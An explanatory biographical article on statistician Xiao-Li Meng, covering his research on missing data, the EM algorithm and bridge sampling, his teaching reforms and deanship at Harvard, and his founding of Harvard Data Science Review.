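# Xiao-Li Meng: statistician, Harvard dean and founding editor of Harvard Data Science Review

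## Education and research on missing data: Fudan, Harvard and Chicago

Xiao-Li Meng, born in Shanghai in 1963, is a Chinese American statistician who holds the Whipple V. N. Jones chair in statistics at Harvard. He works on missing data, statistical computing and the quality of large datasets, and he is the founding editor-in-chief of Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR).

### From a county pre-test to Harvard

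Meng's parents were schoolteachers, and he grew up during the Cultural Revolution, when China had shut its universities. When they reopened, candidates for the national college entrance examination needed a formal high school education, and he had none. He told Dukic in *A conversation with Professor Xiao-Li Meng* that he therefore had to sit a pre-test first. It covered only mathematics and literature, his two strong subjects. He came second in his county on each paper and first on the combined score, which earned him a place in the examination.

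Meng received his bachelor's degree in mathematics from Fudan University in Shanghai in July 1982, according to Harvard University's *Curriculum Vitae of Xiao-Li Meng* (2025). The training was rigorous and narrow. In *Some XL Proposals to Help You Converge to a Better Statistical (Life)*, he told two of his own undergraduates, Hwang and Liu (2014), that students declared a major on their first day and that his one course outside pure mathematics, on the equations of physics, was pretty much pure mathematics too. He taught mathematics at China Textile University from 1982 to 1984, then returned to Fudan, where he completed a graduate diploma in mathematical statistics in July 1986.

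Meng came to statistics through theory. At Fudan he took all seven courses on stochastic processes, the mathematics of quantities that change at random over time, and was fascinated that exact mathematics could describe chance events in the real world. He completed these courses without ever seeing a histogram, the bar chart of frequencies taught in the first weeks of most introductory statistics courses.

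A classmate told Meng to apply to a mix of big, medium and small American departments. People laughed at him for trying Harvard, one of the big ones. He wrote his personal statement about empirical Bayes. Bayesian statistics combines data with a "prior", a description of what the analyst believed beforehand. Some Chinese statisticians at the time thought that a quotation from Mao, which implied that nobody should trust prior knowledge, amounted to a ban on Bayesian methods. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data, so Meng suggested that the authorities might find it easier to allow. He admitted to Dukic that he hardly knew what empirical Bayes was, but the statement helped. Donald Rubin, who became his doctoral adviser, later told him that applicants from mathematics usually bragged about their mathematics, while Meng had tried to make sense of a statistical idea.

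At Harvard, where he arrived in 1986, Meng followed the common advice to take one hard course and one easy one, but he misjudged which was which. He did so well in probability theory, his "hard" choice, that the professor replaced the teaching assistant's model solutions with Meng's. He had expected linear regression to be easy because it seemed to involve only drawing a line. In China he had learned to derive the least-squares formula, which finds the line closest to a set of points, but he had never run it on data. Now he had to plot the residuals (the gaps between the line and the points), and each time he saw a funny shape and transformed a variable, the next plot showed another. He did not know when to stop, and he handed in a stack of computer output containing everything he had tried. The instructor, Augustine Kong, called him in to explain it, but he couldn't. He later told Hwang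 and Liu that checking and extending a model is really hard, and that whether theory or application comes easier depends on a person's earlier training.

Meng had a similar moment in Rubin's seminar on data analysis. When Rubin lectured on the US census, Meng could not see why counting people needed a Harvard professor, and he said that everybody in China had a number. Rubin told the class that Xiao-Li was very innocent.

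Rubin started Meng on computation, which Meng later thought was a shrewd choice. A beginner with an algorithm can run a simulation the same day and have something to look at, but may spend months trying to prove a theorem and get nowhere. Meng compares it to taking someone on a first fishing trip, where they need to catch a fish. Rubin gave him the EM algorithm, which led him to work on missing data.

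### Missing data and multiple imputation

Missing data are values that a study needed but did not observe, such as the income of a respondent who skipped that question. Two obvious repairs are to drop every person with a gap and to fill each gap with the average of the observed values. Austin, White and colleagues (2021) explain in *Missing Data in Clinical Research* that both can bias the results or make them look more certain than they are.

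Suppose five people should have answered a question, but only three did, with 10, 20 and 30. The average is 20, and its standard error, the usual measure of how far off an average may be, is about 5.8. Filling both gaps with 20 leaves the average unchanged but lowers the standard error to about 3.2. This certainty is false because nobody has given any new answers.

Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed, avoids this by filling each gap several times. The analyst builds a model that predicts the missing values from the observed ones, draws each missing value at random from those plausible under the model, and repeats the process to get several complete datasets. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Complex Survey Data using SAS®*, a guide for survey analysts, reports that early research considered five imputations enough for datasets with modest gaps, but that later work has favoured more.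 *Cumulative Risk, Cumulative Outcome*, which followed its subjects for twenty years, used twenty imputations.

The analyst runs the same analysis on every completed dataset and then combines the answers. Suppose five datasets give averages of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, each with a squared standard error of 6. The combined estimate is 20. Its squared standard error is the 6 from ordinary sampling plus 3 for disagreement between the datasets, which is the variance of the five averages (2.5) multiplied by 1 + 1/5. The total is 9, so the standard error is 3. It would be 2.4 if the analyst treated a single filled-in dataset as real.

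All of this depends on an assumption about why the values are missing. The standard version assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on what the study did observe. If rich people skip the income question because they are rich, and nothing else in the survey indicates that they are, the model will fill in incomes that are too low in all five datasets.

Meng's qualifying paper, the first research requirement of his doctorate, came from this area. When Rubin described a way to test hypotheses with multiply imputed data, Meng, by then a little braver, said he could do better, and Rubin told him to try. Meng also worked with Shaw-Hwa Lo on estimating survival times. To combine these projects into one thesis, he looked for a common theme and a fun title, and found both in the idea of complete results for incomplete-data problems. Harvard awarded him the PhD in November 1990.

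He returned to multiple imputation in a 1994 paper on what he calls uncongeniality. The people who fill in missing values, often at a statistical agency, are usually not the people who later analyse the data, and the two groups may assume different models. If the agency's model leaves out a relationship that a researcher later looks for, the filled-in values will make that relationship look weaker. Critics had objected that Rubin's formula for the combined standard error could be wrong even with unlimited data, and Meng told Hwang and Liu that this dispute got him thinking about the mismatch between models.

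### The EM algorithm

The EM algorithm alternates between an expectation step, which estimates what the missing data contribute, and a maximization step, which re-estimates the model, until the answer stabilizes. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, but other people had used versions of the idea for decades. Meng (2006) cites a forerunner from 1926 in his encyclopedia entry *EM Algorithm* and considers the true origin nearly untraceable.

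The 1977 paper opens with an example that Meng has reused. A sample of 197 animals falls into four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model gives these categories the probabilities 1/2 + t/4, (1 − t)/4, (1 − t)/4 and t/4, where t is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The task is to find the maximum likelihood estimate of t, the value that makes these counts most probable.

The first category causes the trouble, because its probability mixes a part that depends on t with a part that does not. So split it in two, one piece with probability 1/2 and the other with probability t/4, and let m be the number of the 125 animals that belong in the t/4 piece. If somebody had recorded m, the rest would be easy. There would be m + 34 animals in categories whose probability grows with t and 38 in categories whose probability shrinks with it, and the estimate would be

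t = (m + 34) / (m + 72).

Nobody recorded m, and in a sense there was nothing to record, because the split is a device introduced by the statistician. EM is widely applicable in large part because statisticians can recast problems with no visible gaps in the data as missing-data problems.

Start from a guess of t = 0.5. The t/4 piece then makes up 0.125 of the first category's total probability of 0.625, which is one fifth, so the expectation step puts m at a fifth of 125, or 25. The maximization step gives t = 59/97, about 0.608. With that new value m becomes 29.15 and t becomes 0.624. The iterations continue like this:

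| Step | Estimate of t | Distance from final answer | Share of previous distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50000 | 0.12682 | |
| 1 | 0.60825 | 0.01857 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 0.62432 | 0.00250 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.62649 | 0.00033 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 0.62678 | 0.00004 | 13.3% |

The final answer is 0.6268. Solving a quadratic equation gives the same answer, so this problem doesn't require EM, but that makes it a good example of how the method works.

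The last column settles at 13.28%, which is the fraction of the information about t that is missing because m is unknown. Each new estimate depends partly on the real counts and partly on an m computed from the previous estimate, so some of the old error carries over. With nothing missing, EM would finish in one step. With 13% of the information missing, it cuts the error a thousandfold in about four steps, but with 90% missing it would need about 66. This is why people who use EM on very incomplete data complain that it is slow.

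In 1991, Meng and Rubin used the same number to calculate a standard error, which EM does not provide with its estimate. Their supplemented EM algorithm measures how fast the iterations converge and uses that rate to correct the standard error that complete data would have given. In the animal example, the squared standard error would be 0.0023 if m were known. Dividing by 1 − 0.1328 gives 0.0026, the correct squared standard error for the observed data.

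No round of EM lowers the likelihood, so the algorithm is stable. It can still stop at a local peak, so Meng recommends running it from several scattered starting points. He also objects to studies of the properties of "EM estimators", since EM is only a way to compute an estimate that someone has already defined. Such misuse probably results from EM's popularity. When Meng and Steven Pedlow surveyed the literature in 1992, they found more than 1,000 articles related to EM in nearly 300 journals, about 85% of them outside statistics.

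### ECM and the proof that was wrong

The animal example has one unknown and a one-line maximization step. Real models can have dozens of unknowns, and finding the best values for all of them together may require an iterative search inside the algorithm's main loop. In 1993, Meng and Rubin addressed this problem with the expectation/conditional maximization algorithm, or ECM. It keeps the expectation step unchanged but splits the maximization step into pieces, holding some of the unknowns fixed while finding the best values for the rest, then swapping. This is a bit like climbing a hill by walking only north or south until the ground stops rising, then only east or west.

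ECM keeps EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls. It usually, though not always, needs more rounds than EM, which Meng considers a worthwhile tradeoff because each round is much simpler to program. In *On the Rate of Convergence of the ECM Algorithm* (1994), Meng extended the result about missing information from EM to ECM and warned that intuitions that hold for complete-data algorithms can fail when data are missing.

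Meng had learned to be careful with that theorem from an earlier version in his thesis. He spent five days on it with little sleep, mostly because he could not find a satisfying intuition for why the result should be true. When he showed Rubin a proof, Rubin glanced at it and said "Can't be!" Rubin was right, and Meng saw the error when he finally found the intuition. He has told his students the story ever since to show that the right intuition matters as much as the right proof. He also thinks intuition can be learned, as he learned it from Rubin, who kept asking him whether a result made sense until he began to ask himself first.

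### Chicago and bridge sampling

Meng joined the University of Chicago as an assistant professor in 1991, became an associate professor in 1997 and a full professor in 2000. He ran the statistics department's consulting program for his first three years and won a university award for graduate teaching in 1997–98.

At Chicago, Meng and David van Dyk, who received his doctorate there in 1995, made EM faster by finding better ways to invent the missing data, on the principle that inventing less makes EM run faster. For the multivariate t distribution, a common model, the improved algorithm differs from the old one only in the number by which it divides a sum. In some of their examples, it needed 90% fewer iterations.

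The main result of the decade, though, was bridge sampling, which concerns normalizing constants. The total area under a probability curve must be 1. Statisticians often know the shape of a curve, q, but not the area under it, the normalizing constant c, so they cannot compute the probability density p = q/c. Simulation methods can still draw random values from p. People usually want the ratio of two such areas, c₁/c₂, for example to judge which of two models the data support better. Missing data lead to the same problem, because the likelihood of the observed data is the normalizing constant for the distribution of the missing data. In genetics, where researchers locate disease genes using family trees with many unrecorded relatives, computing this likelihood directly is often infeasible.

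The standard approach was importance sampling: draw values from the second distribution and average q₁/q₂ over them. This works when the second distribution regularly produces values that are typical of the first. If it rarely does, the average hangs on a few freak draws. In 1996 Meng and Wong, in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*, proposed drawing from both distributions and using

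c₁/c₂ = E₂[q₁α] / E₁[q₂α],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over draws from the first and second distributions and α is almost any function one likes. The proof takes a line. The top is the integral of q₁q₂α divided by c₂, the bottom is the same integral divided by c₁, and the integral cancels.

It cancels only if it isn't zero, so the two distributions must overlap somewhere, and the more they overlap the better the estimate. One can read α as defining a third distribution in the space between the two, and then draws from each side need only reach the middle. That is the bridge. Meng and Wong tested the idea on two bell curves of equal width, moving their centres apart, with 100 draws in all. The entries below are standard errors as a share of the true ratio:

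| Distance between centres | Importance sampling | Best bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% |
| 3 | 900% | 40% |
| 4 | 29,810% | 74% |
| 5 | 2,683,400% | 144% |

When the distributions are a distance of 1 apart, a bridge helps little. At a distance of 3, the estimate is rough with a bridge and useless without one. Meng and Wong acknowledge that even the best bridge fails by a distance of 5, and the remedy is to add more bridges or first shift the distributions closer together.

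The best α depends on c₁/c₂, the ratio being estimated. Meng and Wong therefore guess the ratio, use it to compute α, use α to get a better estimate of the ratio, and repeat, much as in the EM algorithm. They proved that this procedure converges. In a later trial by Meng and Stephen Schilling, on a model for test scores, two or three rounds were often enough, and importance sampling had 5 to 30 times the mean-squared error of bridge sampling.

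Meng and Wong doubted they were the first to find such a simple identity, and Charles Bennett had in fact published it in 1976. He used it to compute differences in free energy, which physicists need the same ratios to calculate and which determine which state of a system is more stable. Bennett also gave the optimal α, but without a proof, and he did not discuss whether the loop converges. Meng and Wong credited him at length and added the proofs and extensions to more than two distributions. They also brought the identity to statisticians, many of whom were still drawing from one distribution twenty years after Bennett showed that drawing from two could be far better.

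The sequel, *Simulating Normalizing Constants* (Gelman and Meng, 1998), took the number of bridges to infinity, which turns them into a continuous path. Physicists had again got there earlier, with a method they call thermodynamic integration. Gelman and Meng wrote that they had "started from scratch" without knowing about it, and blamed poor communication between fields. Meng told Dukic that he was even prouder of the methods after learning that physicists had been using them, since it meant he and his collaborators had been as creative as some great physicists.

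Meng also worked with Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern on posterior predictive p-values, which check a Bayesian model by simulating new datasets from it and counting how often they look at least as unusual as the real one. His Harvard University faculty page, *Xiao-Li Meng*, lists their main paper, from 1996, among his selected publications.

### The COPSS Presidents' Award

In 2001, the year he returned to Harvard as a professor, Meng won the COPSS Presidents' Award, given annually by the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies. He was 38. According to his Harvard CV, the award is for the outstanding statistician under forty; the Institute of Mathematical Statistics now gives the limit as the 41st birthday, with some exceptions.

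Simply Statistics' *Samuel Kou wins COPSS Award* (2012) quotes the rules, which allow the committee to honour either one contribution of extraordinary merit or an outstanding body of work. Meng's record fits the second description better. EM and multiple imputation existed before he arrived at Harvard, and Bennett found the bridge identity before he did. Meng proved results about these methods, extended them to problems they could not handle and made them fast enough to use. Many other researchers used his results, and the newsletter Science Watch ranked him among the world's 25 most cited mathematicians for articles published between 1991 and 2000, almost exactly his Chicago years.

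## Leading Harvard's statistics department and graduate school

Meng chaired Harvard's statistics department from 2004 to 2012. When he started, very few undergraduates were choosing statistics. He thought poor teaching was largely to blame, and he tried to change both the courses and the people who taught them.

### What Meng wanted to change

When Meng told people what he taught, they often replied that statistics was the hardest course they had ever taken, or that they had hated it. Undergraduates told him that AP Statistics, the high school version, had put them off for good. In *Statistics* (2009), an essay for Harvard students, Meng blamed his own profession, because too few statisticians had presented the subject as a way of thinking rather than a set of tools.

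In *Desired and Feared* (2009), a paper for those colleagues, Meng wrote that statistics was commonly seen as easy to teach but hard and boring to learn. He wanted it to be hard to teach but easy and fun to learn. Departments often let anyone with a quantitative degree teach introductory courses. Meng wanted teachers with wide knowledge, a deep grasp of the foundations, practical experience, communication skills and a passion for teaching, and thought a course could fail if its teacher lacked any one of these. He expected other chairs to ask where they would find such people, and answered that the list would help even if many teachers fell short of it, just as a speed limit slows drivers even though many exceed it.

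Scientists also wanted more than technique. One anthropologist, who could teach students how to run a chi-square test (a standard check on whether two categories are related), asked Meng to teach them when to use it and when not to. Meng had seen what can go wrong without that judgment. A social scientist he calls Pat was about to announce that a much-discussed difference between groups hardly existed, because the estimates were tiny in every group. Meng knew little about the subject, but he knew that groups that small should give scattered results. Pat's assistant had pooled the data in various ways until a model fitted, then used the model to predict the differences, which the pooling had made small.

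### The happy course

Meng's best-known course began when he and a graduate student, Wee Lee Loh, talked over wine about teaching the statistics of wine. They added chocolate, romance, health and money as topics, and recruited more graduate students to what they called the happy team. Lock and Meng (2010), in *Real-Life Module Statistics*, describe roughly monthly dinners that began with toasts and moved on to arguments about teaching. Between dinners, smaller groups found data, made slides and wrote problem sets. Team members later led small classes as the course's teaching fellows. "Real-Life Statistics: Your Chance for Happiness (or Misery)" first ran in spring 2008. Meng told the Harvard Gazette, in *Making statistics not just palatable, but delicious* (2008), that the course would show statistics in use without making students learn lots of formulas.

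The course spent about two weeks on each of five real-life topics and introduced techniques as the topics called for them, whereas most introductory courses work through techniques roughly in order of difficulty. The romance module began with designing a questionnaire about first dates, then used real speed-dating data to find what predicts attraction. In the finance module, each group invested a virtual $10,000 and tracked its value for the rest of the term. The richest team won a tour of the company that manages Harvard's endowment, and the team that gave the best range for its prediction won dinner with the happy team.

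The medical module compared two treatments for kidney stones, a complaint Meng has had himself. His essay for students gives the counts, from a 1986 study:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 cured (93%) | 234 of 270 cured (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 cured (73%) | 55 of 80 cured (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 cured (78%) | 289 of 350 cured (83%) |

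Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It happened because three quarters of the patients on A had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of those on B. If both treatments had been used on the same mix of stones as in the whole study, A would have cured about 83% of patients and B about 78%, so a patient who looked only at the bottom row would pick the wrong treatment.

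Students answered questions in class with clickers, handheld devices that record each person's choice. Lock and Meng report that attendance was always above 90%, even though the lectures went online straight afterwards, but participation, mostly by clicker, counted for 15% of the grade. They also quote an email from one student who enjoyed the finance module, but they did not test whether the class learned more than a conventional one would have. They admit that the course took a great deal of preparation and that the two-week slots left little time to linger. Another drawback was that students met logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, before linear regression, which is simpler, though Lock and Meng came to see this as a freedom.

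### Teaching doctoral students to teach

The other main reform was Stat 303, "The Art and Practice of Teaching Statistics", a year-long course that the department required of every first-year doctoral student. Meng taught it with Joseph Blitzstein, a colleague whose probability lectures later became famous. The course was meant to make students better teaching fellows and speakers in general.

Meng planned a course of this kind for each stage of the doctorate, and says that students had asked for much of it. All the tenured and tenure-track faculty contributed to the second-year course, in which students practised problems that did not belong to any identifiable textbook chapter. Third-year students took a research idea all the way to publication and learned how to read and answer referees' comments. A workshop on job applications and interviews was to follow.

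In 2008 the department won a $25,000 prize from the graduate school for innovation in graduate education, and it spent part of the money on a massage chair that students had asked for. Each year Harvard gives five teaching fellows the Derek C. Bok Award for excellent teaching. Anasu reports in *GSAS Appoints New Dean* that a statistics student won one every year from 2007 to 2011. This is a strong record for a small department, although the award began only in 2007, so there are no earlier years for comparison.

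### The growth in concentrators

The number of undergraduate concentrators, Harvard's word for majors, rose steeply, though the counts differ. Anasu gives 16 in 2007 and 75 in 2011, based on the student handbook. The Harvard Gazette's *New dean for GSAS* reports a rise from a single digit to more than 70 during Meng's time as chair, which is consistent with Anasu's figures if the single digit dates from around 2004. *Statistics Department Hopes to Continue Growth* (Abu and Jain, 2011) reports a rise from 5 in 2005 to only 50 in 2011. The Harvard Crimson later reported 20 concentrators in 2008 and 196 in 2015, based on department records.

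Statistics was growing elsewhere too. Pierson (2013), in *Growing Numbers of Stats Degrees*, and Amstat News' *Statistics* provide figures for comparison:

| | Period | Start | End | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard concentrators (handbook) | 2007–2011 | 16 | 75 | 47% |
| Harvard concentrators (department records) | 2008–2015 | 20 | 196 | 39% |
| University of Minnesota majors | 2004 to about 2014 | 34 | 224 | about 20% |
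| US bachelor's degrees (survey) | 2005–2010 | 527 | 856 | 10% |
| US bachelor's degrees | 2003–2013 | 526 | 1,678 | 12% |

At the national growth rate of 12% a year, Harvard's 16 concentrators would have become about 25 by 2011, so the national trend accounts for only a small part of the rise to 75. This comparison somewhat overstates Harvard's relative growth, because small programmes can multiply quickly and degrees lag behind students' choice of major by a year or two. Still, the gap is large enough that something at Harvard must explain most of it.

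The happy course probably explains little. For its first two years it admitted only students who had already taken a statistics course, so it could not have introduced anyone to the subject. Stat 110, Blitzstein's probability course and the gateway to the concentration, is a more likely explanation. Its enrolment rose from 90 in 2005–06 to 188 in the autumn of 2008, and Meng said that Blitzstein had doubled it single-handedly. The department also held lunches and information sessions on the uses of statistics, and students told Abu and Jain that they liked its small size and accessible professors.

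Meng deserves some credit for the growth in statistics concentrators because he made teaching a priority as chair. But the number of concentrators more than doubled again in the years after he left the post, and Harvard Magazine's *Strong growth in Harvard sciences enrollment* (2017) describes strong growth in computer science and strong interest in applied mathematics, neither of which he ran. These figures don't establish his precise share of the credit, since we don't know how many students would have chosen statistics without him.

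The faculty did not grow nearly as fast as the student body. By 2017 professors were struggling to find enough advisers and research projects, and the department was a third to half the size of its main competitors.

### Dean of the graduate school

Meng became dean of Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences (GSAS) on 15 August 2012. He said the school had made his dream come true by paying his way when he was "literally a village boy on the other side of the globe".

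The dean of GSAS has less power than the title suggests. GSAS oversees all of Harvard's PhD programmes, including those taught in other schools such as medicine. But it sits within the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, whose dean, then Michael Smith, controlled far more money. Theda Skocpol, who held Meng's post from 2005, said it was neither organisationally powerful nor well funded, according to Harvard Magazine's *Doctoral Director* (2008). A GSAS dean therefore has to persuade people and raise money.

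Emma Dench, the Roman historian who succeeded Meng as dean of the graduate school, credited him in her *Dean's Message* (2018) with expanding professional development for students and strengthening ties with alumni around the world. Meng (2017) recalls that a former student sent him the largest cheque of his life, with a note asking him to call, and that the gift paid for a new Center for Writing and Communicating Ideas. Meng had long cared about how well researchers explain themselves, and the center extended that concern to the whole graduate school. A master's degree in data science, run jointly by computer scientists and statisticians, was also created during his term and took its first students in 2018.

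Money was the main constraint. Harvard's endowment lost almost $2 billion in the 2016 fiscal year, and the Faculty of Arts and Sciences drew about half its operating income from it. Smith announced in early 2017 that graduate admissions would fall by 4.4%, as Florence and Karr report in *FAS Will Cut Grad Student Admissions by 4.4 Percent*. GSAS set the figure with Smith, other deans and the offices of the president and provost. They chose to admit fewer people rather than cut support for current students, most of whom had at least five years of guaranteed funding. Some of those students worried that they would have to teach larger classes.

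### The union dispute

In 2015, graduate students who taught classes and assisted with research went public with a campaign for a union. They argued that they were employees as well as students and wanted to bargain collectively over pay and benefits. Harvard's president, Drew Faust, opposed the campaign, saying that a union would turn mentoring into a labour relationship.

In October 2015 Meng wrote to deans and programme directors affirming her position, but he also called for a "full and open conversation" with students. *GSAS Dean Reaffirms Opposition to Grad Student Union* (Bernhard and Steinman, 2015) describes the guidelines sent with his message, which told faculty not to threaten or interrogate union supporters but encouraged them to explain the disadvantages of joining, such as annual dues. John Nicoludis, a chemistry student in the campaign, welcomed the offer of discussion and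 said "it sounds like we are being heard."

Harvard took a firmer position in February 2016, when it and eight other universities filed a brief against graduate unions with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that rules on who may unionise. Smith and Meng told faculty that unions would disrupt academic programmes and financial aid and infringe academic freedom. Abigail Weil, a doctoral student and organiser, said the students did not want to be adversaries and wanted "to come to the table as equals" (Yared, 2016, *Harvard Files Amicus Brief Against Graduate Student Unionization*).

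In August the board ruled that students at private universities could unionise, and Harvard scheduled a vote for November. The day before voting began, Meng emailed students, urging them to vote and reminding them that elections depend on who turns out. He pointed out that New York University had the only graduate union at a private university, and that it was narrower than the one Harvard's students proposed. He wrote that, as a statistician, he knew "the dangers of relying on a sample size of one". Dixon and Yared (2016) report in *Deans Email Students Before Historic Union Vote* that Weil accused the administration of disregarding empirical evidence.

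Meng was right that one union was too few to show that unions work, but the same objection applied to the brief that he and Smith had defended nine months earlier. It cited the same single university as grounds for "near certainty" that bargaining would do irrevocable damage.

The students voted against a union by 1,526 to 1,396, but the labour board set the result aside because the voter lists were inadequate. They voted again in April 2018, when Meng was on sabbatical, and the union won by 1,931 to 1,523, Harvard Magazine's *News Briefs* (2018) reports. Harvard agreed to negotiate with the union.

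### Leaving the deanship

Meng's Harvard University CV lists him as dean from 2012 to 2017, when his active service ended, while the official list of deans on Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Dean* page has 2012 to 2018, when his appointment ended. He finished his first five-year term in summer 2017 and went on sabbatical, with Dench as interim dean. He wrote in his *Dean's Message* (2017) that he would return for a second term, but decided against it in early 2018. He formally stepped down on 30 June 2018, and Dench became the permanent dean the next day.

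He used the sabbatical to study the statistical foundations of data science, plan a journal and help two statistical societies work out what statisticians should contribute to the new field. He was founding president of the New England Statistical Society in 2017–18 and president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2018–19. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 2020. It cited his work on computation and missing data, and his ability as chair and dean to get independent people with different motives and tastes to work together.

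## Founding Harvard Data Science Review

The journal Meng planned on his sabbatical became Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR). He used its first two issues to argue that data science, the work of producing, processing and analysing data, is too broad to be a single discipline.

### The launch

Harvard set up its Data Science Initiative in 2017 to connect statistics, computer science and related fields across the university. According to Harvard Gazette's *Multimedia data science platform launches*, Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR) was the initiative's first publication and was inspired by Harvard Business Review and Harvard Law Review. In a 2023 HDSR newsletter, Meng recalled that nearly every university wanted a piece of the data science pie, so he and his colleagues decided to bake another one for everyone to share. They started work in 2018 and launched the journal on 2 July 2019, after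 a year of planning and "a good number of sleepless nights".

MIT Press publishes HDSR on PubPub, a web platform where anyone can read the articles free and comment on them. The first issue had 14 articles. Harvard's provost, Alan Garber, wrote about what educated citizens should know about data science. Another article used statistics to judge whether John Lennon or Paul McCartney wrote particular Beatles songs, and included music that readers could play. A third predicted which drugs the US Food and Drug Administration would approve, including some still waiting for a decision.

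The launch announcement, which MIT News adapted as *MIT Press and Harvard Data Science Initiative launch the Harvard Data Science Review*, promised to combine a research journal, an educational publication and a popular magazine. In *Introducing The Harvard Data Science Review*, a Stats + Stories podcast episode from the same year, Meng said he set no length limit, but the content had to justify the length and the writing had to be engaging. Technical papers also had to include a summary that a journalist could use. He was considering a competition for students, including high school students, to write such summaries, because they would have to understand an article to put it in plain language.

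The journal's tagline offers "microscopic, telescopic, and kaleidoscopic" views of data science. Meng's microscopic example was a study of why scientists reuse other people's data. Scientists who only want a comparison tend to work alone, while those who hope for a new discovery usually bring in the people who collected the data, because they need to know much more about it. His telescopic example was an essay on the future of AI by the computer scientist Michael Jordan, which he published with 11 responses. None of the writers could be sure what would happen, and Meng, as a statistician, wanted readers to see how much their views varied. The kaleidoscopic view refers to the journal's variety, which includes Recreations in Randomness, a column on sport, art and other pastimes.

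### How the editors choose articles

According to Harvard Data Science Review's *Submissions* page, the editors filled the first volume only with work they had requested. They then began inviting papers after screening, which is still broadly the rule. Under the journal's *General Guidelines*, anyone may send a proposal, and the editors decide whether to invite a full paper. Special issues can work differently; for example, in a 2025 call for papers on digital twins (computer models updated to match something real, such as a city), the journal asked for complete manuscripts from the start.

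At least two referees, who know the author's identity but remain anonymous themselves, then assess each paper. The journal accepts papers that are already in a public online archive, but normally not those published in another peer-reviewed publication. Authors keep their copyright, and the editors may post an accepted paper before copy-editing it.

Meng learned how much the journal depended on invitations when he took another sabbatical. From July 2021 to December 2022, Francesca Dominici and David Parkes, who directed the Data Science Initiative, ran HDSR in his place. The board largely stopped seeking out articles in 2022. Meng compared that year's submissions with those of the first three years and concluded that the board's efforts brought in more than 60% of submissions. He took this as a reason to recruit harder. The board's large role in bringing in articles also means that the contents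 of HDSR depend heavily on what its editors think data science is.

### The artificial ecosystem

Meng set out his idea of data science in the inaugural editorial, "Data Science: An Artificial Ecosystem". By "artificial" he meant that people created data science and that it relies heavily on computers, as AI does, not that it was fake. He called it an "ecosystem" because its parts depend on and change one another, and because, like a natural ecosystem, it can suffer disasters. He had in mind the effects of AI and other new technology on society.

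In a December 2019 interview published by The Scholarly Kitchen, Meng explained the idea to Kevin Guthrie, president of the education non-profit ITHAKA. At a meeting on AI, he had seen a speaker show two advertisements from the same university. The first promoted a computer science major to undergraduates who wanted to solve all the problems in the world. The second promoted the arts and sciences to graduates who wanted to solve all the problems created by computer science. The first advertisement had provoked his "statistical ego", but he thought that whoever paired them understood data science very well.

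Several readers of the first issue asked why Meng did not just call data science a transdisciplinary field. He replied in *Five Immersive 3D Surroundings of Data Science* (Meng, 2019), his editorial for the second issue, that the word suggests an assembly of separate parts. His co-editor Robert Lue explained that a biologist and a lawyer may solve a problem together in a transdisciplinary project without changing their disciplines much, whereas species in an ecosystem evolve because of their contact with one another.

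Statistics was Meng's main example. For about a century statisticians had supplied methods to other fields, which produced specialities such as biostatistics and econometrics, and they felt great about it. He told Guthrie that they now also felt threatened and wondered whether anyone would value their profession in 10 or 20 years. The spread of data science was changing their research and their teaching, though he thought the teaching was changing too slowly.

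The "3D surroundings" of the title are five sets of three, and Meng illustrated most of them with articles from the second issue:

| Surrounding | One of Meng's examples |
|---|---|
| Academia, government and industry | 24 US agencies must each fill three senior data posts, 72 in all |
| Humanities, social sciences and STEM | Screening more than 900 medications for links to suicide, using claims from over 150 million patients |
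| Spatial, temporal and structural | Linking records that come from different places, times and formats |
| Novice, apprentice and expert | Teaching people who need very different amounts of data science |
| Philosophical, analytical and practical | Asking why people use black-box AI models when they don't need to |

Meng wrote that the 13 articles in the issue further demonstrated the "ecosystemic nature" of data science. They are weak evidence for it, because the editors had solicited everything in the first volume. An editor who believes that data science includes philosophy and philology will ask philosophers and philologists to write for his journal, whether or not he is right. Meng knows this problem well, and a month later he told Guthrie that "selection, selection, selection" was what disturbed him most about data science.

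The 72 government posts are better evidence, since a law created them and Meng had no part in choosing them. But they show only that many organisations want data science, which is compatible with the view that it is a discipline. Meng's claim that data science changes the disciplines it touches needs evidence like his account of statistics, which he based mostly on his own experience.

### Is data science a discipline?

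Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR) has not always described data science as its editor does. Its early *Mission and Scope* statement said that HDSR would help to shape data science as a rigorous and globally impactful "discipline". The launch announcement changed "discipline" to "multidisciplinary field", a phrase also used on NC State University's *Harvard Data Science Review* page. That phrase is closer to Meng's view, but it is also close to the description he rejected in his second editorial.

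Meng told Guthrie that most people, including himself until he worked on HDSR, thought of data science as a new discipline, which to an administrator means a new department. He thought this was "the wrong way to go". He pointed out that universities rarely have a Department of Science or a Department of Social Science but do have schools of both, and said data science is on that scale. He praised the University of California, Berkeley, for creating a university-wide division.

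David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, had already made a good case for data science as a separate discipline. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he first rejected the popular arguments for it. He argued that big data did not set the field apart, because census-takers had handled data on roughly today's scale for more than 200 years. The skill of splitting a calculation across many computers did not set it apart either, because he regarded that as a way of coping with the limits of current machines. Nor was a shortage of qualified job applicants enough to make it a science.

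Donoho turned instead to John Tukey, who had argued in 1962 that data analysis was a science in its own right. Tukey required a science to have intellectual content, an understandable organisation, and experience as the final test of the validity of its claims. Mathematics does not meet the third requirement, because mathematicians test claims by proof. Tukey thought data analysis met all three, even though it is defined by a problem found everywhere rather than by a subject such as rocks or cells.

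Donoho divided the full discipline into six areas:

1. gathering, preparing and exploring data
2. representing and transforming data
3. computing with data
4. modelling data
5. visualising and presenting data
6. science about data science

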